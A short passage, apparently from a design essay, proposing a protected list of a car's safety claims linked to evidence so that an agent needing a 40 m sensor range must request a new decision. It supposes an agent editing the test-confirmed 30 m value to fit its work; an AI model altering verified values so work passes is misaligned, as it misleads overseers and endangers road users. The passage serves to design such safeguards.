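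For the car, the protected list should contain each postulate's exact claim and a link to its evidence. An agent that needed a sensor range of 40 m would then have to request a new decision instead of editing the 30 m that the tests had confirmed. The list can't stop whoever makes that decision from accepting a guess, so the brake log matters more than the lock on the file.
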